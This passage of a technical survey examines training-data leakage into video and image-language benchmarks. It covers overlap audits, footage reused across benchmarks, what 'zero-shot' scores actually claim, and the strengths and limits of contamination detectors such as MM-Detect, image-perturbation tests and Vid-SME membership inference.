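The V-JEPA-LM team used only the training split of each source, but 147 test questions still shared a video with the training data. A split separates training and test clips only within one dataset, and other people can still build a new test from the training clips. TVBench, which tests whether models follow the order of events, includes videos from the training split of another benchmark, Perception Test, so anyone who trains on that split as intended also trains on TVBench test footage.

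Most of the other overlap comes from Charades, a collection of home videos. MVBench and TVBench both took Charades clips through STAR, a set of questions about them. LLaVA-Video-178K, a large public training collection, contains some of the same clips. The five shared files in *Redirecting Teacher Supervision* are also Charades videos. TemporalBench, which tests fine detail in actions, shares YouTube videos with Kinetics-700.

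Xie and colleagues' training data overlaps with Video-MME for a different reason. Video-MME is a general test of video understanding, and its long part has 300 videos with three questions each. The team built its own benchmark, SightLine, from 108 of these videos and kept them out of training. It seems to have drawn training footage from Video-MME too, which would explain why another 100 of the long videos are among its training sources. The training questions differ from Video-MME's own, so only the footage leaked.

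### What the comparisons could miss

The V-JEPA-LM team compared YouTube identifiers without their clip timestamps, so its count may include clips that come from the same upload but share no footage. The count also misses re-uploads and renamed files. This makes the zeros for the nine other test sets less certain than they look, since a benchmark that renumbers its files would show no matches however much footage it shared. The team says its released file lists include every training clip, so others can compare the footage itself.

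*Redirecting Teacher Supervision* uses file hashes, which can identify renamed files but not altered ones. The team also didn't check whether its model and the benchmark used the same moments of the five videos.

None of these audits covers everything the finished model learned from. V-JEPA-LM relies on a frozen video encoder, and the 175 sources don't include the footage used to train it. HTM-Align has the same problem, though it is probably milder here because V-JEPA-LM's encoder learned from video without any text. Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, so a video outside their 789 sources may still have been in that model's training data. In *Redirecting Teacher Supervision*, the small model learned from the outputs of a larger one, which could pass on what it had learned from any test videos in its own training data.

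A model also may not have trained on every clip in its data pool. The V-JEPA-LM team drew about 4.5 million training examples from a pool of 7.2 million, so some of the shared clips may never have been used.

### Dropping the shared questions

The simplest way to check whether an overlap matters is to remove the affected questions and recalculate the score. When the V-JEPA-LM team did this for its own models and other developers' models, no model's score moved by more than 0.42 points on any benchmark, or by more than 0.04 points on the average of all twelve test sets.

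A shift of 0.42 points implies a large gap between shared and other questions. On TVBench, which has the highest share of affected questions, the gap would be

$$\frac{0.42}{0.0226} \approx 19 \text{ points},$$

and it would be larger still on the other two benchmarks. But 57 questions have a sampling error of about 6 points, and 0.42 is the most extreme result from about twenty models and three affected benchmarks. Chance could produce much of it. The shared questions may also simply be easier or harder than the rest.

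The similar results for other developers' models would be a useful control if those models had never trained on the shared clips, but Charades and Perception Test are public, and many developers may have used them.

The shift is too small to explain the main results. The 4-billion-parameter V-JEPA-LM model scored 74.8% on TVBench, 9.3 points above the best competing model of its size. On MVBench, which also has shared clips, it scored 2.1 points below that model.

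*Redirecting Teacher Supervision* gives the exact counts for one version of its model. It answered 2,601 of MVBench's 4,000 questions correctly, including four of the five on shared videos. Without those five, the score changes from

$$\frac{2{,}601}{4{,}000} = 65.025\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2{,}597}{3{,}995} = 65.006\%.$$

The change would have been tiny whatever the model had answered. If a model gets $C$ of $N$ questions right, and someone deletes $k$ questions of which it got $c$ right, the new score is

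$$\frac{C-c}{N-k}.$$

Since $c$ is between 0 and 5, the new score is between 64.98% and 65.11%. The five answers themselves can have raised the published score by at most about 0.04 points.

The same reasoning applies to the comparison between training methods. On MVBench, the paper's new method beat a simpler one by 0.70 points for the smaller of two models. Even if the five answers and the rounding had favoured the new method as much as possible, its lead would still be above 0.56 points.

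### Why deletion can't undo the training

Deleting test questions doesn't change the model, so anything it learned from the shared videos can still affect its answers to the remaining 3,995 questions. MVBench has other questions about Charades clips, and training on videos from the same home may help with these, much as sibling clips did on MSR-VTT. The model may also have become more familiar with how people act out activities for Charades.

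Call the published model $M$, and let $M'$ be the same model trained without the shared videos. The effect on the remaining questions is

$$S_{\text{clean}}(M) - S_{\text{clean}}(M'),$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the score without the deleted questions. Recalculating the score gives only the first term. The second requires another training run.

*Redirecting Teacher Supervision* acknowledges this limit. The missing effect is probably small in its case, because the five videos appear in six training examples, and the questions in those examples differ from the test questions. The final stage of training used 2,400 examples once each, so if all six belong to that stage, they are 0.25% of it. The recalculated score adds no evidence that the effect is small.

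A large overlap can affect results even on the test videos that aren't in the training data. If a third of the test videos are in the training data, the model may learn a lot about the kinds of video the benchmark's builders chose, and the other two-thirds no longer provide a clean comparison.

### Scores on shared and unshared videos

Xie and colleagues separated the Video-MME questions by whether the video was among their training sources. They then compared the model before and after their training:

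| Questions about | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos among the training sources | 300 | 173 (57.7%) | 191 (63.7%) | 18 (6.0 points) |
| Other videos | 600 | 304 (50.7%) | 360 (60.0%) | 56 (9.3 points) |
| All videos | 900 | 477 (53.0%) | 551 (61.2%) | 74 (8.2 points) |

Of the 74 additional correct answers, 56 came from the 600 questions about videos outside the training sources. If the model had improved only by memorizing shared footage, its score on those questions should have stayed about the same.

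Before Xie and colleagues trained the starting model, it already scored 7.0 points higher on shared videos than on the others. After training, the gap was 3.7 points. Someone who saw only the later scores might attribute that gap to leakage.

The comparison can't rule out an effect from the shared footage. The gain on shared videos was 3.3 points smaller than the gain on the others, but if about a third of the answers changed between correct and incorrect, the sampling error of that difference would be about 4 points. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from the shared videos, no benefit or some harm. The two groups also contain different questions, and the model may have had more room to improve on one group.

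There is a bigger problem with the gain itself. The starting model often ran out of time or wrote too much, and gave a valid answer to only 729 of the 900 questions. After training, the model gave 849 valid answers. Missing answers count as wrong, so finishing more often raises the score. Among valid answers, the share that were correct barely changed:

$$\frac{477}{729} = 65.4\% \text{ before}, \qquad \frac{551}{849} = 64.9\% \text{ after}.$$

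The whole gain of 74 could therefore come from finishing more answers. Some of it may instead come from better understanding of video, since the questions the starting model failed to finish may have been harder than average, but the total score doesn't show how much came from each.

Unfinished answers could also distort the comparison between shared and other videos. The paper gives only the total number of missing answers, 171, but suppose for illustration that 40 were about shared videos and 131 were about the others. The starting model would then have been right on 173 of 260 valid answers about shared videos (66.5%) and 304 of 469 about the others (64.8%). Most of the original seven-point gap would disappear, and the larger gain on the other videos might only mean that the starting model had left more of those questions unfinished. Counting valid answers separately for each group would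 resolve this.

SightLine provides better evidence that the training helped on footage outside the 789 sources, because none of its videos were among them. When the models could search the videos, both gave valid answers to all 310 questions, and correct answers rose from 66 to 131. But the same system wrote the training tasks and the test questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of question. The LVBench comparison is uninformative because only two of its questions were about a shared video.

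### One video in several benchmarks

Benchmarks also share footage with one another. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, partly by comparing hashes of the videos' contents. They found 923 videos that appeared in more than one benchmark, and a tenth of the questions used one of these videos.

They also counted 2,893 pairs of matching videos across benchmarks. If each pair is the same video in two benchmarks, that is about three pairs per video. A video in benchmarks A, B and C makes three pairs (A–B, A–C and B–C), so many of the shared videos probably appear in three or more benchmarks. The true overlap is likely higher, since these hashes can miss altered copies.

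This reuse lets a single leaked video affect several scores. If a recording of a street market appears in three benchmarks, with three questions in one, two in another and one in the third, training on it exposes a model to the footage for six questions. If the model does well on all three benchmarks, readers may take the results as three separate confirmations, although the same training video contributed to each. The Charades clips have this effect in V-JEPA-LM, where they account for questions with shared footage in both MVBench and TVBench.

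Reuse also makes cleaning more efficient. Removing the street-market video from the training data would clean all three benchmarks at once, provided the developer searched for copies under every name.

### Scores that repeat the same evidence

Test material shared between benchmarks is a problem even for a model that never trained on it. Researchers average scores over several benchmarks partly because chance errors tend to cancel out. If two benchmarks contain the same questions, the errors on those questions are the same, and averaging can't cancel them.

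Take two tests of $n$ questions each, with a share $f$ of identical questions about the same videos. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer, scored 1 or 0, and different questions are independent, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+f}{2}.$$

With 1,000 questions per test and scores near 50%, each test has a sampling error of 1.6 points. Averaging two tests with no shared questions or videos reduces this to 1.1. If the tests share 43% of their questions, the error is 1.3, and if they share all of them, it stays at 1.6. Results on different questions about the same video are less closely linked than results on repeated questions, but a dark or confusing recording can make all the questions about it harder.

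Song and colleagues sampled up to 300 questions from each benchmark and compared their wording. In the sample from KFS-Bench, which tests how well models choose which frames to examine, 43% of the questions closely matched questions in the LongVideoBench sample. Most of the matching pairs were identical word for word.

PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI are probably two copies of one benchmark. Their samples shared 191 questions, all but one of them identical, and produced nearly the same scores. Both benchmarks contain 1,214 questions, and Song and colleagues cite the same paper for both. The audit still counts them separately among its 115 benchmarks, listing one under temporal understanding and the other under reasoning and knowledge.

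Similar questions also allow answers to leak from one benchmark to another. Song and colleagues tested a program that ignores the video and copies the answer to the most similar question it has already been given. When it could use only earlier questions from the same benchmark, it beat chance by a median of 5.7 points. Adding questions from the other benchmarks raised the median to 9.3. On VURB, which shares questions with Video-MME and MVBench, the margin rose from 64.3 points to 69.8. Some of the gain comes from questions about different videos that share a template and an answer. A developer who trains on one benchmark's answers may therefore raise the score on another without using any of its footage.

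New benchmarks can inherit these problems from old ones. SightLine's questions are new, but its 108 videos already had 324 published questions in Video-MME. Three videos in the part of LVBench that Xie and colleagues used also appear in SightLine. Song and colleagues assembled an 840-question test from 76 existing benchmarks, so its questions were already public. They allow only one question per video, which makes the questions more independent of one another, but a model may have trained on any of the 76 sources.

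A benchmark's publication date is a poor guide to whether a model could have trained on its footage, because the videos may come from older benchmarks. Benchmark builders who reuse videos can help by listing the other benchmarks that contain each one. Developers could then remove every known copy before training, and anyone averaging scores across benchmarks could see how much footage those benchmarks share.

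## Does a zero-shot score mean the model has never met the task?

A zero-shot score usually means only that nobody trained the model further for the test. The model may already have trained on the same kinds of action, or even on the benchmark's own training split. El Assadi and colleagues tested all 33 of their models zero-shot in this sense, although five had already trained on datasets behind eight of the benchmark's 23 tasks.

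### Four claims behind one word

People use "zero-shot" for at least four different claims about what a model trained on. Suppose a benchmark asks models to recognise 20 actions, including archery. It has 1,000 training clips and 400 test clips, and no source video has clips in both sets. A developer trains a model on the training clips and then tests it.

| Claim | Is it true of this model? |
|---|---|
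| It trained on no test clip | Yes, the developer kept all 400 out |
| It trained on no clip from the benchmark's training part | No, it trained on all 1,000 |
| It trained on no example of the test categories | No, it trained on clips labelled "archery" |
| It trained on no similar task | No, it practised naming the action in a short clip |

Leaving out the 1,000 clips would make only one more of these claims true. If the developer trained on Kinetics-700 instead, the model would still learn archery from other people's clips.

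None of this is leakage, and the score remains a fair estimate of how well the model recognises new archery clips. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would recognise an action it has seen no examples of. The claim about similar tasks is the hardest to make today, because CLIP and its successors are trained to match pictures to descriptions.

### Category overlap in action recognition

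Around 2020, action recognition researchers used "zero-shot" to mean that the model had to recognise categories of action for which it had no training examples, using only their names. The model learned to match a clip's vector to the vector for its action's name, and at test time it chose the test category whose name had the nearest vector. A model trained on "javelin throw" and "shot put" might recognise "hammer throw" this way.

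Researchers usually split a dataset's categories at random, trained on half and tested on the rest. But many took their video features from a network that had already trained on Kinetics-400, an earlier Kinetics collection with 400 categories. If $Y_u$ is the set of test categories, $Y_s$ the training categories and $Y_p$ the pre-training categories, the claim requires both

$$Y_s \cap Y_u = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad Y_p \cap Y_u = \emptyset.$$

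The random split guaranteed only that the training and test categories differed.

One remedy is to remove the overlapping categories before pre-training. In *Rethinking Zero-shot Video Classification* (2020), Brattoli, Perona and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Kinetics-700, leaving out every category whose name had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the name of a test category. This removed 36 categories too close to those in UCF101 or HMDB51, a set of 51 actions taken from films and the web. They removed another 59 to test the same model on ActivityNet as well.

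The second removal lowered accuracy on UCF101 from 37.6% to 35.3%, and on HMDB51 from 26.9% to 24.8%. These drops probably come from having less varied training data, because both versions already excluded the categories closest to those two tests. Measuring how much category overlap helps would require a comparison with a version trained on all 700 categories, which the paper doesn't report.

Comparing category names also misses some overlaps. UCF101 has a category called "typing" and Kinetics has one called "using computer", and the clips show much the same thing. In *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021), Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues therefore compared the footage too. They ran a Kinetics-trained network on every test video to see which Kinetics category it chose, and checked the closest matches by hand. Broader categories counted as matches, so "playing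 cricket" in Kinetics ruled out both "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling". "Pizza tossing" remained a valid test category because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics clips of "making pizza".

By this standard, Kinetics-400 covered 70 of UCF101's 101 categories and 29 of HMDB51's 51. It also covered 13 of the 16 categories in a collection of Olympic sports, and the remaining three were too few for a test.

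Their TruZe split puts every overlapping category on the training side and tests on the remaining 31 from UCF101 and 22 from HMDB51. They compared it with the average of ten random splits of the same sizes:

| Method | UCF101, random | UCF101, TruZe | HMDB51, random | HMDB51, TruZe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latem | 21.4% | 15.5% | 17.8% | 9.4% |
| SYNC | 22.1% | 15.3% | 18.1% | 11.6% |
| BiDiLEL | 21.3% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
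| OD | 28.4% | 22.9% | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| E2E | 46.6% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| CLASTER | 47.1% | 45.2% | 36.6% | 33.2% |

Every method scored lower on TruZe than on the random splits, by 1.1 to 8.9 points. E2E, Brattoli and colleagues' model, lost the least, as expected of a network trained without the closest categories. CLASTER also lost little, although it used features from a network trained on all of Kinetics-400, so overlap evidently helps some methods more than others. This can distort comparisons between methods. For example, on HMDB51, E2E beat OD by 2.6 points on the random splits and by 9.8 on TruZe.

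To test whether the TruZe categories are just harder to recognise, Gowda and colleagues replaced the network's features with hand-crafted ones, which track points as they move through a video and need no pre-training. The gap between the random splits and TruZe almost disappeared. This is good evidence that pre-training on Kinetics caused most of the gap, because harder categories should have lowered the scores with either kind of feature.

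Gowda and colleagues also tried few-shot tests, in which the model gets a few labelled examples of each test category. With three examples per category, one model's accuracy on HMDB51 was 66.9% on the usual split and 49.8% on TruZe. This comparison is weaker because it uses a single fixed split with only ten test categories, and one set of ten may just be easier than the other.

These results describe an earlier generation of models. *Is Temporal Prompting All We Need For Limited Labeled Action Recognition?* (2025) reports 79.6% for UCF101 and 48.6% for HMDB51 on TruZe, with a model built on CLIP. But TruZe excludes only the categories in Kinetics-400. *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2023) describes another test with the same limit, which treats 220 categories from the larger Kinetics-600 as unseen. CLIP's training images very likely include actions such as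 tossing a pizza, and it is no longer practical to list the actions that are absent from such a model's training data.

### When a model trains on the benchmark's training part

Developers of current video models, such as the V-JEPA-LM team, often include the training parts of benchmark datasets in their instruction data (questions or requests about videos, paired with answers). This is legitimate because those parts are meant for training, but it makes comparisons with models that weren't trained on them unequal.

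A model that trains on a benchmark's training split learns how the annotators phrase things, which categories they distinguish and how long an answer they expect. Such training roughly doubled the HowTo100M model's R@1 on MSR-VTT. If one model scores 50% on a benchmark after such training and another scores 45% without it, the lower-scoring model may well be better on footage from outside the benchmark.

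In an early study with images, *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 20 benchmarks with the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about pictures. For text, it looked for shared runs of eight words, ignoring runs that were common in the training data. For images, it converted each picture into a sequence of 32 codes and looked for shared runs of eight codes, so a match covers about a quarter of the picture.

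| Benchmark | Image overlap | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 68.6% | 26.5% |
| VQAv2 (photos) | 46.2% | 2.9% |
| COCO (photo captions) | 46.1% | 22.2% |
| POPE (objects in photos) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 36.1% | 4.1% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6.1% | 26.0% |
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 2.7% | 3.6% |

LLaVA-NeXT's training data included data from ChartQA, VQAv2, COCO and DocVQA, which explains most of the high figures. POPE has its own questions but takes its pictures from COCO. AI2D shares few pictures with the training data, but about a quarter of its text overlaps, so the training data may include similar questions about other diagrams.

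The image figures don't measure the share of test pictures that leaked, because different pictures can also match. Two different charts with the same layout, for example, could match over a quarter of their area. Zhang and colleagues found both exact duplicates and pictures that were only similar.

They didn't measure how much the overlap raised scores, but their results suggest it had some effect. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT scored 54.8% on ChartQA and 74.4% on DocVQA, compared with 18.2% and 28.1% for the older LLaVA-1.5 of the same size. On MMMU, where there was little overlap, the two models scored 35.1% and 35.3% respectively. Training on chart and document questions probably accounts for some of the gain, but LLaVA-NeXT also accepts higher-resolution images, which make small print easier to read.

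### How MVEB reports what a model has trained on

MVEB, the benchmark that El Assadi and colleagues published in June 2026, gives each model a zero-shot percentage. The method comes from a benchmark for text models, and *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes it. If there are $n_{\text{total}}$ tasks and $n_{\text{train}}$ of them match a training dataset that the model's developers declared, the percentage is

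$$z = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

MVEB has 23 tasks, so a model with four matches gets $19/23$, or 83%.

| Model | Tasks with declared overlap | Zero-shot percentage |
|---|---|---|
| LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 0 | 100% |
| e5-omni-7B | 0 | 100% |
| X-CLIP (three versions) | 0 | 100% |
| V-JEPA 2 (eight versions) | 1 | 96% |
| eBind-full | 4 | 83% |
| PE-AV-base | 8 | 65% |
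| UME-R1-7B | 8 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | Unknown | Not available |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Unknown | Not available |

If a developer does not disclose a model's training data, a simple count finds no overlap and gives the model a zero-shot score of 100%. El Assadi and colleagues therefore mark such models as "not available". An early version of the text leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data, so it hid models whose developers admitted to some overlap but still listed those whose developers disclosed nothing.

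The unknown cases include some of the best models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B leads MVEB's ranking for text and video without sound, with an average score of 60.9, and outsiders can't tell how many of those tasks were new to it.

The percentage is most useful together with the list of overlapping tasks, because one figure for the whole benchmark can't show which scores to doubt. PE-AV-base, a model from Meta that matches video, sound and text, declares training data from VALOR-32K, a set of captioned clips with sound. It scores 76.7 out of 100 at finding one of these clips from its caption, compared with 59.1 for LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B. On YouCook2, where neither model declares any overlap, PE-AV-base scores 15.4 and LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B scores 52.7. PE-AV-base's lead on VALOR-32K could come from training on that data, but it also leads by 9 points on Panda-70M, a collection of YouTube clips for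 which it declares no overlap, so it may just suit some kinds of video better than others.

Tasks are matched to training data by dataset name, which causes errors. El Assadi and colleagues attribute X-CLIP's high scores on Kinetics to its training on Kinetics labels, yet their table lists it as 100% zero-shot, possibly because X-CLIP's developers declared a different version of Kinetics from the one in the 23 tasks. The V-JEPA 2 models lose 4% because of a Kinetics-700 task with sound, which they can't be tested on because they have no audio input. The Kinetics-600 task they are tested on isn't among the 23, so it doesn't count.

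A model can also be rated 100% when an earlier stage of its training is undisclosed. e5-omni-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and its developers declare no datasets that overlap with MVEB. But the training data of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is unknown. The 100% therefore covers only the later stage, and e5-omni-7B may have been exposed to any of the 23 tasks earlier.

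## Can leakage be detected when the training data are secret?

Existing tests can detect some leakage when the training data are secret. They can usually identify a model that has trained on a benchmark several times, but they are much less reliable when a few test items are scattered among millions of training examples. None of them measures how much leakage has raised a score.

Most of these tests change an item in a way that shouldn't make it harder for a model with the relevant skill. A model that got the original right only because it had memorised the answer should do worse on the changed version. The tester only needs to query the model, so this works even if the developer discloses nothing about the training data.

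### Reordering options and rewording captions

In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) built MM-Detect, a pair of tests of this kind for models that take images and text.

For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the answer options so that the correct one always changes position, and keeps the image and the question the same. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" will then answer incorrectly.

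For captioned images, the model has to fill in a missing word:

1. Software translates the caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning.
2. A program blanks out one noun, verb or adjective in the original caption and one in the reworded caption, choosing each at random.
3. The model receives the image with each caption and supplies the missing word.

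A model that can recognise a bike in the picture should be able to fill in the missing word "bike" in either the original caption or a reworded one. If it does much better with the original wording, it may have memorised the captions. Choosing the missing word at random adds some noise, because one caption may lose an easy word and the other a hard one.

Both tests compare the percentage of correct answers before the change (CR) with the percentage afterwards (PCR):

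$$\Delta = \text{PCR} - \text{CR}.$$

Suppose a model gets 620 of 1,000 questions right. After the options are shuffled, 90 of those answers become wrong and 60 of the wrong answers become right, so the model now has 590 right. Then

$$\Delta = 59.0 - 62.0 = -3.0 \text{ points}.$$

MM-Detect also reports the share of items that went from right to wrong, here 9%, as a sign that individual items leaked. This share is a poor guide to leakage because uncertain models often change their answers. A model that guessed at random among four options would go from right to wrong on $0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 19%, of questions even without leakage. On one benchmark, the model with the highest share (17.7%) was also the least accurate (28.2%).

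To check that $\Delta$ responds to real leakage, the team trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on data that included 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA. $\Delta$ fell from about zero to between −2.1 and −3.4. The leak raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average with the options in their original order, and by 5.9 points after shuffling. The models had evidently learned which answers were right as well as their positions in the list, so a $\Delta$ of −3 doesn't mean that leakage raised the score by three points.

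A negative $\Delta$ can also come from legitimate training. LLaVA's usual training data include COCO's training captions, and training without them changed $\Delta$ on the COCO validation photos from −3.2 to −0.6.

### What MM-Detect found in twelve models

The team tested nine open models and three proprietary ones on ScienceQA, MMStar (questions meant to require the image) and three caption collections: COCO, NoCaps and Vintage. These are the values of $\Delta$ for half of the models:

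| Model | ScienceQA, training part | ScienceQA, test part | MMStar | COCO | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.3 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Phi-3-vision | −0.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
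| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |

Song, Lai and colleagues concluded that both open and proprietary models show leakage, and that it is generally worse in proprietary models and on older benchmarks. The evidence for this is thin. They count a multiple-choice $\Delta$ of −0.2 as minor leakage, but sampling error is often larger than that. On the ScienceQA test part, 10.5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers went from right to wrong and 11.8% went the other way, so the error on $\Delta$ is about

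$$\sqrt{\frac{0.105 + 0.118}{1{,}340}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 5.3 points when the answer options were shuffled, which is too large a drop to be sampling error. It could have a cause other than leakage, since some models favour certain answer positions. Shuffling raised Yi-VL-6B's score by 5.2 points, which memorisation can't explain, and whatever caused that gain could lower another model's score.

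Some leakage may come from the text used to train a model's language component before any training on images. Researchers gave six of these language models the MMStar questions without the pictures and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. LLaMA2-7B still answered 25.6% correctly, and the others between 3.4% and 13.2%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' training text had included the questions. LLaMA2-7B said "I don't know" to 238 of the 1,000 questions, so it was right on 256 of the 762 it attempted, or 34%. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but a model could also do this without leakage by ruling out implausible options.

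### Changing the picture so that the memorised answer is wrong

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, edit the image and the answer together. In one example, the question asks for the speed limit on a road, and they change the sign in the photo from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign will answer 45, while a model that has memorised the original item will probably answer 35.

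For each question, a new answer is picked at random from the existing options. GPT-4o then writes a detailed description of a scene in which that answer would be correct. An image generator draws the scene, following the outlines of the original photo to keep the composition the same. Finally, people discard any image that doesn't clearly support the new answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and about a third of MMStar's 1,500.

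The team then needed models that had definitely trained on the test. They took LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B and trained them on the benchmark questions for one, two or three passes. They used four training methods. One of these, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, while the other three change some or all of the model's own weights. These are some of the results on RealWorldQA:

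| Model | Training on the test | Original images | Edited images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 52.05% | 56.36% | +4.31 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LoRA, 1 pass | 62.73% | 51.36% | −11.37 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LoRA, 3 passes | 79.55% | 44.77% | −34.78 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | All weights, 1 pass | 56.36% | 54.32% | −2.04 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 70.45% | 71.36% | +0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | LoRA, 3 passes | 88.86% | 61.59% | −27.27 |
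| Qwen2-VL-7B | All weights, 3 passes | 87.50% | 40.45% | −47.05 |

Across both benchmarks, all 48 contaminated versions scored lower on the edited images, but neither clean model did. The drop also appeared when the team had trained the models on reworded questions. It appeared with real photos too. The team trained LLaVA on one half of a set of paired photos, where the same question has a different answer for each photo in a pair, and its accuracy was up to 46 points lower on the other half.

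Earlier detectors did much worse on the same models. CircularEval rotates the answer options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right every time. After three passes of LoRA training on MMStar, LLaVA scored 54.34% normally and 55.56% with rotation, so the test gave no sign of leakage. Another detector replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which should make the question easier for an uncontaminated model. It detected none of the six contaminated versions of LLaVA on MMStar, but five of the six on RealWorldQA. Detectors that measure how well the model predicts the benchmark's text, and one that removes the images, also gave inconsistent results.

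Park and colleagues list MM-Detect among the methods that fail, but they say it masks images, when its caption test masks words. CircularEval's result is a better reason to doubt MM-Detect's option test, because both methods depend on the model having memorised an answer's position.

### Does a drop in score prove leakage?

An edit can change an item's difficulty as well as defeat memorisation. Let $D$ be the change in score that comes from difficulty alone, and $L$ the loss that comes from memorised answers no longer working. The tester sees only

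$$\Delta = D - L.$$

If the edited items are harder than the originals, $D$ is negative and a clean model can look contaminated. Park and colleagues argue that their edited items are no harder, because clean models did at least as well on them as on the originals. This argument depends on having tested clean models, although they present needing no clean model for comparison as an advantage of their method.

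Edited items that are easier than the originals can hide a leak. Clean LLaVA scored 31.5 points higher on the edited MMStar images than on the originals, so memorisation had to shift that difference by more than 31.5 points before a model would score lower on the edited images. One LoRA pass was enough to do this, raising the original score by 14.8 points and lowering the edited score by 25.1, a total effect of 39.8 points when calculated from unrounded scores. A leak with half that effect would have left the model with a gain of about 12 points, and it would have passed as clean.

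A small drop may also be due to chance. With 440 questions, the sampling error of $\Delta$ is probably 2 or 3 points, but Park and colleagues treat any drop as evidence of leakage. On RealWorldQA, their test came within four questions of falsely flagging Qwen2-VL-7B, a clean model.

Running a leakage detector on a model that can't have trained on the benchmark helps to expose false alarms. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* did this with a detector that checks whether a benchmark is more predictable to a model in its published order than in a shuffled one. One recent model appeared to have memorised the order of PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. But so did BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model chosen because it was unlikely to have trained on medical questions. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, which could make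 the published order easier for any model to predict. Two other detectors in the paper also gave positive results for BLIP-2.

A model can show no drop and still be contaminated, because it can memorise an item and also learn the skill behind it. InternVL2-8B's training data included ScienceQA, but its $\Delta$ on the ScienceQA training set was only −0.3 because it answered about 94% of the questions correctly in either order.

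Leakage can also produce a drop on edited images without raising the score on the originals. In their most realistic experiment, Park and colleagues mixed all of RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. The resulting model lost 1.82 points on the edited images, so they counted it as contaminated. But it scored 51.82% on the original images, slightly below the clean model's 52.05%, so training on the test had apparently not helped it.

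None of these tests is well suited to detecting leaks of footage without the test questions, which are common in video. A model trained on a test clip and its narration, but not the question, has no memorised answer to detect. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which compares a model's confidence before and after a question is reworded, acknowledges that this comparison mainly picks up memorised text and can't isolate leaked images.

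### Was this video in the training data?

Membership inference tries to detect leakage directly, by looking for differences in how a model responds to videos it trained on and videos it didn't. Li, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Vid-SME*, developed a version for video that gives the model the frames in their natural order and then in reverse. They expect a model to be more confident about a video it trained on when the frames are in order, and to lose more of that confidence when they are reversed.

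They measure confidence from the probabilities $p_j$ that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of one) as it reads the frames. Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when it is spread widely. One way to calculate their version is to start with the number of tokens that the model is in effect choosing between:

$$N = \Big(\sum_j p_j^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

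If ten tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, $N$ is 10. The entropy is then

$$S = \frac{N^{1-r} - 1}{1-r},$$

where $q$ depends on how much motion the video contains and $r$ on how much its brightness changes. They subtract the reversed entropy from the natural one at each position in the sequence, then average either all the differences or only the lowest ones. If a video's entropy is 2.0 forwards and 2.6 backwards, its score is −0.6. A video with 2.2 and 2.4 scores −0.2, which makes it less likely to be a training video. The tester needs access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

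The table gives the best results from six versions of the method, using 16 frames per video. AUC is the chance that the method rates a random training video as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many training videos the method finds when it wrongly flags 5% of outside videos.

| Model tested | Training videos from | Outside videos from | AUC | Training videos found |
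|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-XL-NExT-QA-7B | NExT-QA | NExT-QA | 0.548 | 10.6% |
| Video-XL-CinePile-7B | CinePile | MLVU | 0.840 | 42.0% |
| LongVA-Caption-7B | Video-XL | VDC | 0.556 | 5.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Video-Instruct-100K | Video-XL | 0.601 | 7.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | Video-Instruct-100K | Video-XL | 0.757 | 20.4% |

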